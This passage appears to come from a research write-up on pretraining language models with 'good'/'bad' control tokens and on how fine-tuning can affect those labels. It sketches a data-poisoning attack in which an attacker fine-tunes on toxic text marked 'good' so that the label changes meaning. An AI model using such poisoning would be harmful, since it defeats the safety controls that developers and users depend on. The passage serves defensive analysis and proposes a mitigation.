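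An attacker could change a label's meaning by fine-tuning the model on toxic text marked "good". None of the studies here tried this either, but the results with harmful answers suggest that the effect would be far larger than if it depended only on the share of "good" text that is toxic. For example, if pretraining contained a million "good" sentences, 0.1% of them toxic, adding 2,000 toxic ones would raise that share only to 0.3%.

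Ordinary fine-tuning could unintentionally weaken a label's effect. Most public instruction datasets have no control tokens. If a developer leaves them out, the model learns to answer questions in a setting where the label never appears, and the label may have little effect there. If the developer adds the "good" token to every answer, any careless or harmful answer in the dataset becomes an example of "good" text. Scoring and labelling the fine-tuning data in the same way as the pretraining data would avoid both problems and continue to train the model on the contrast between "good" and "bad" text.
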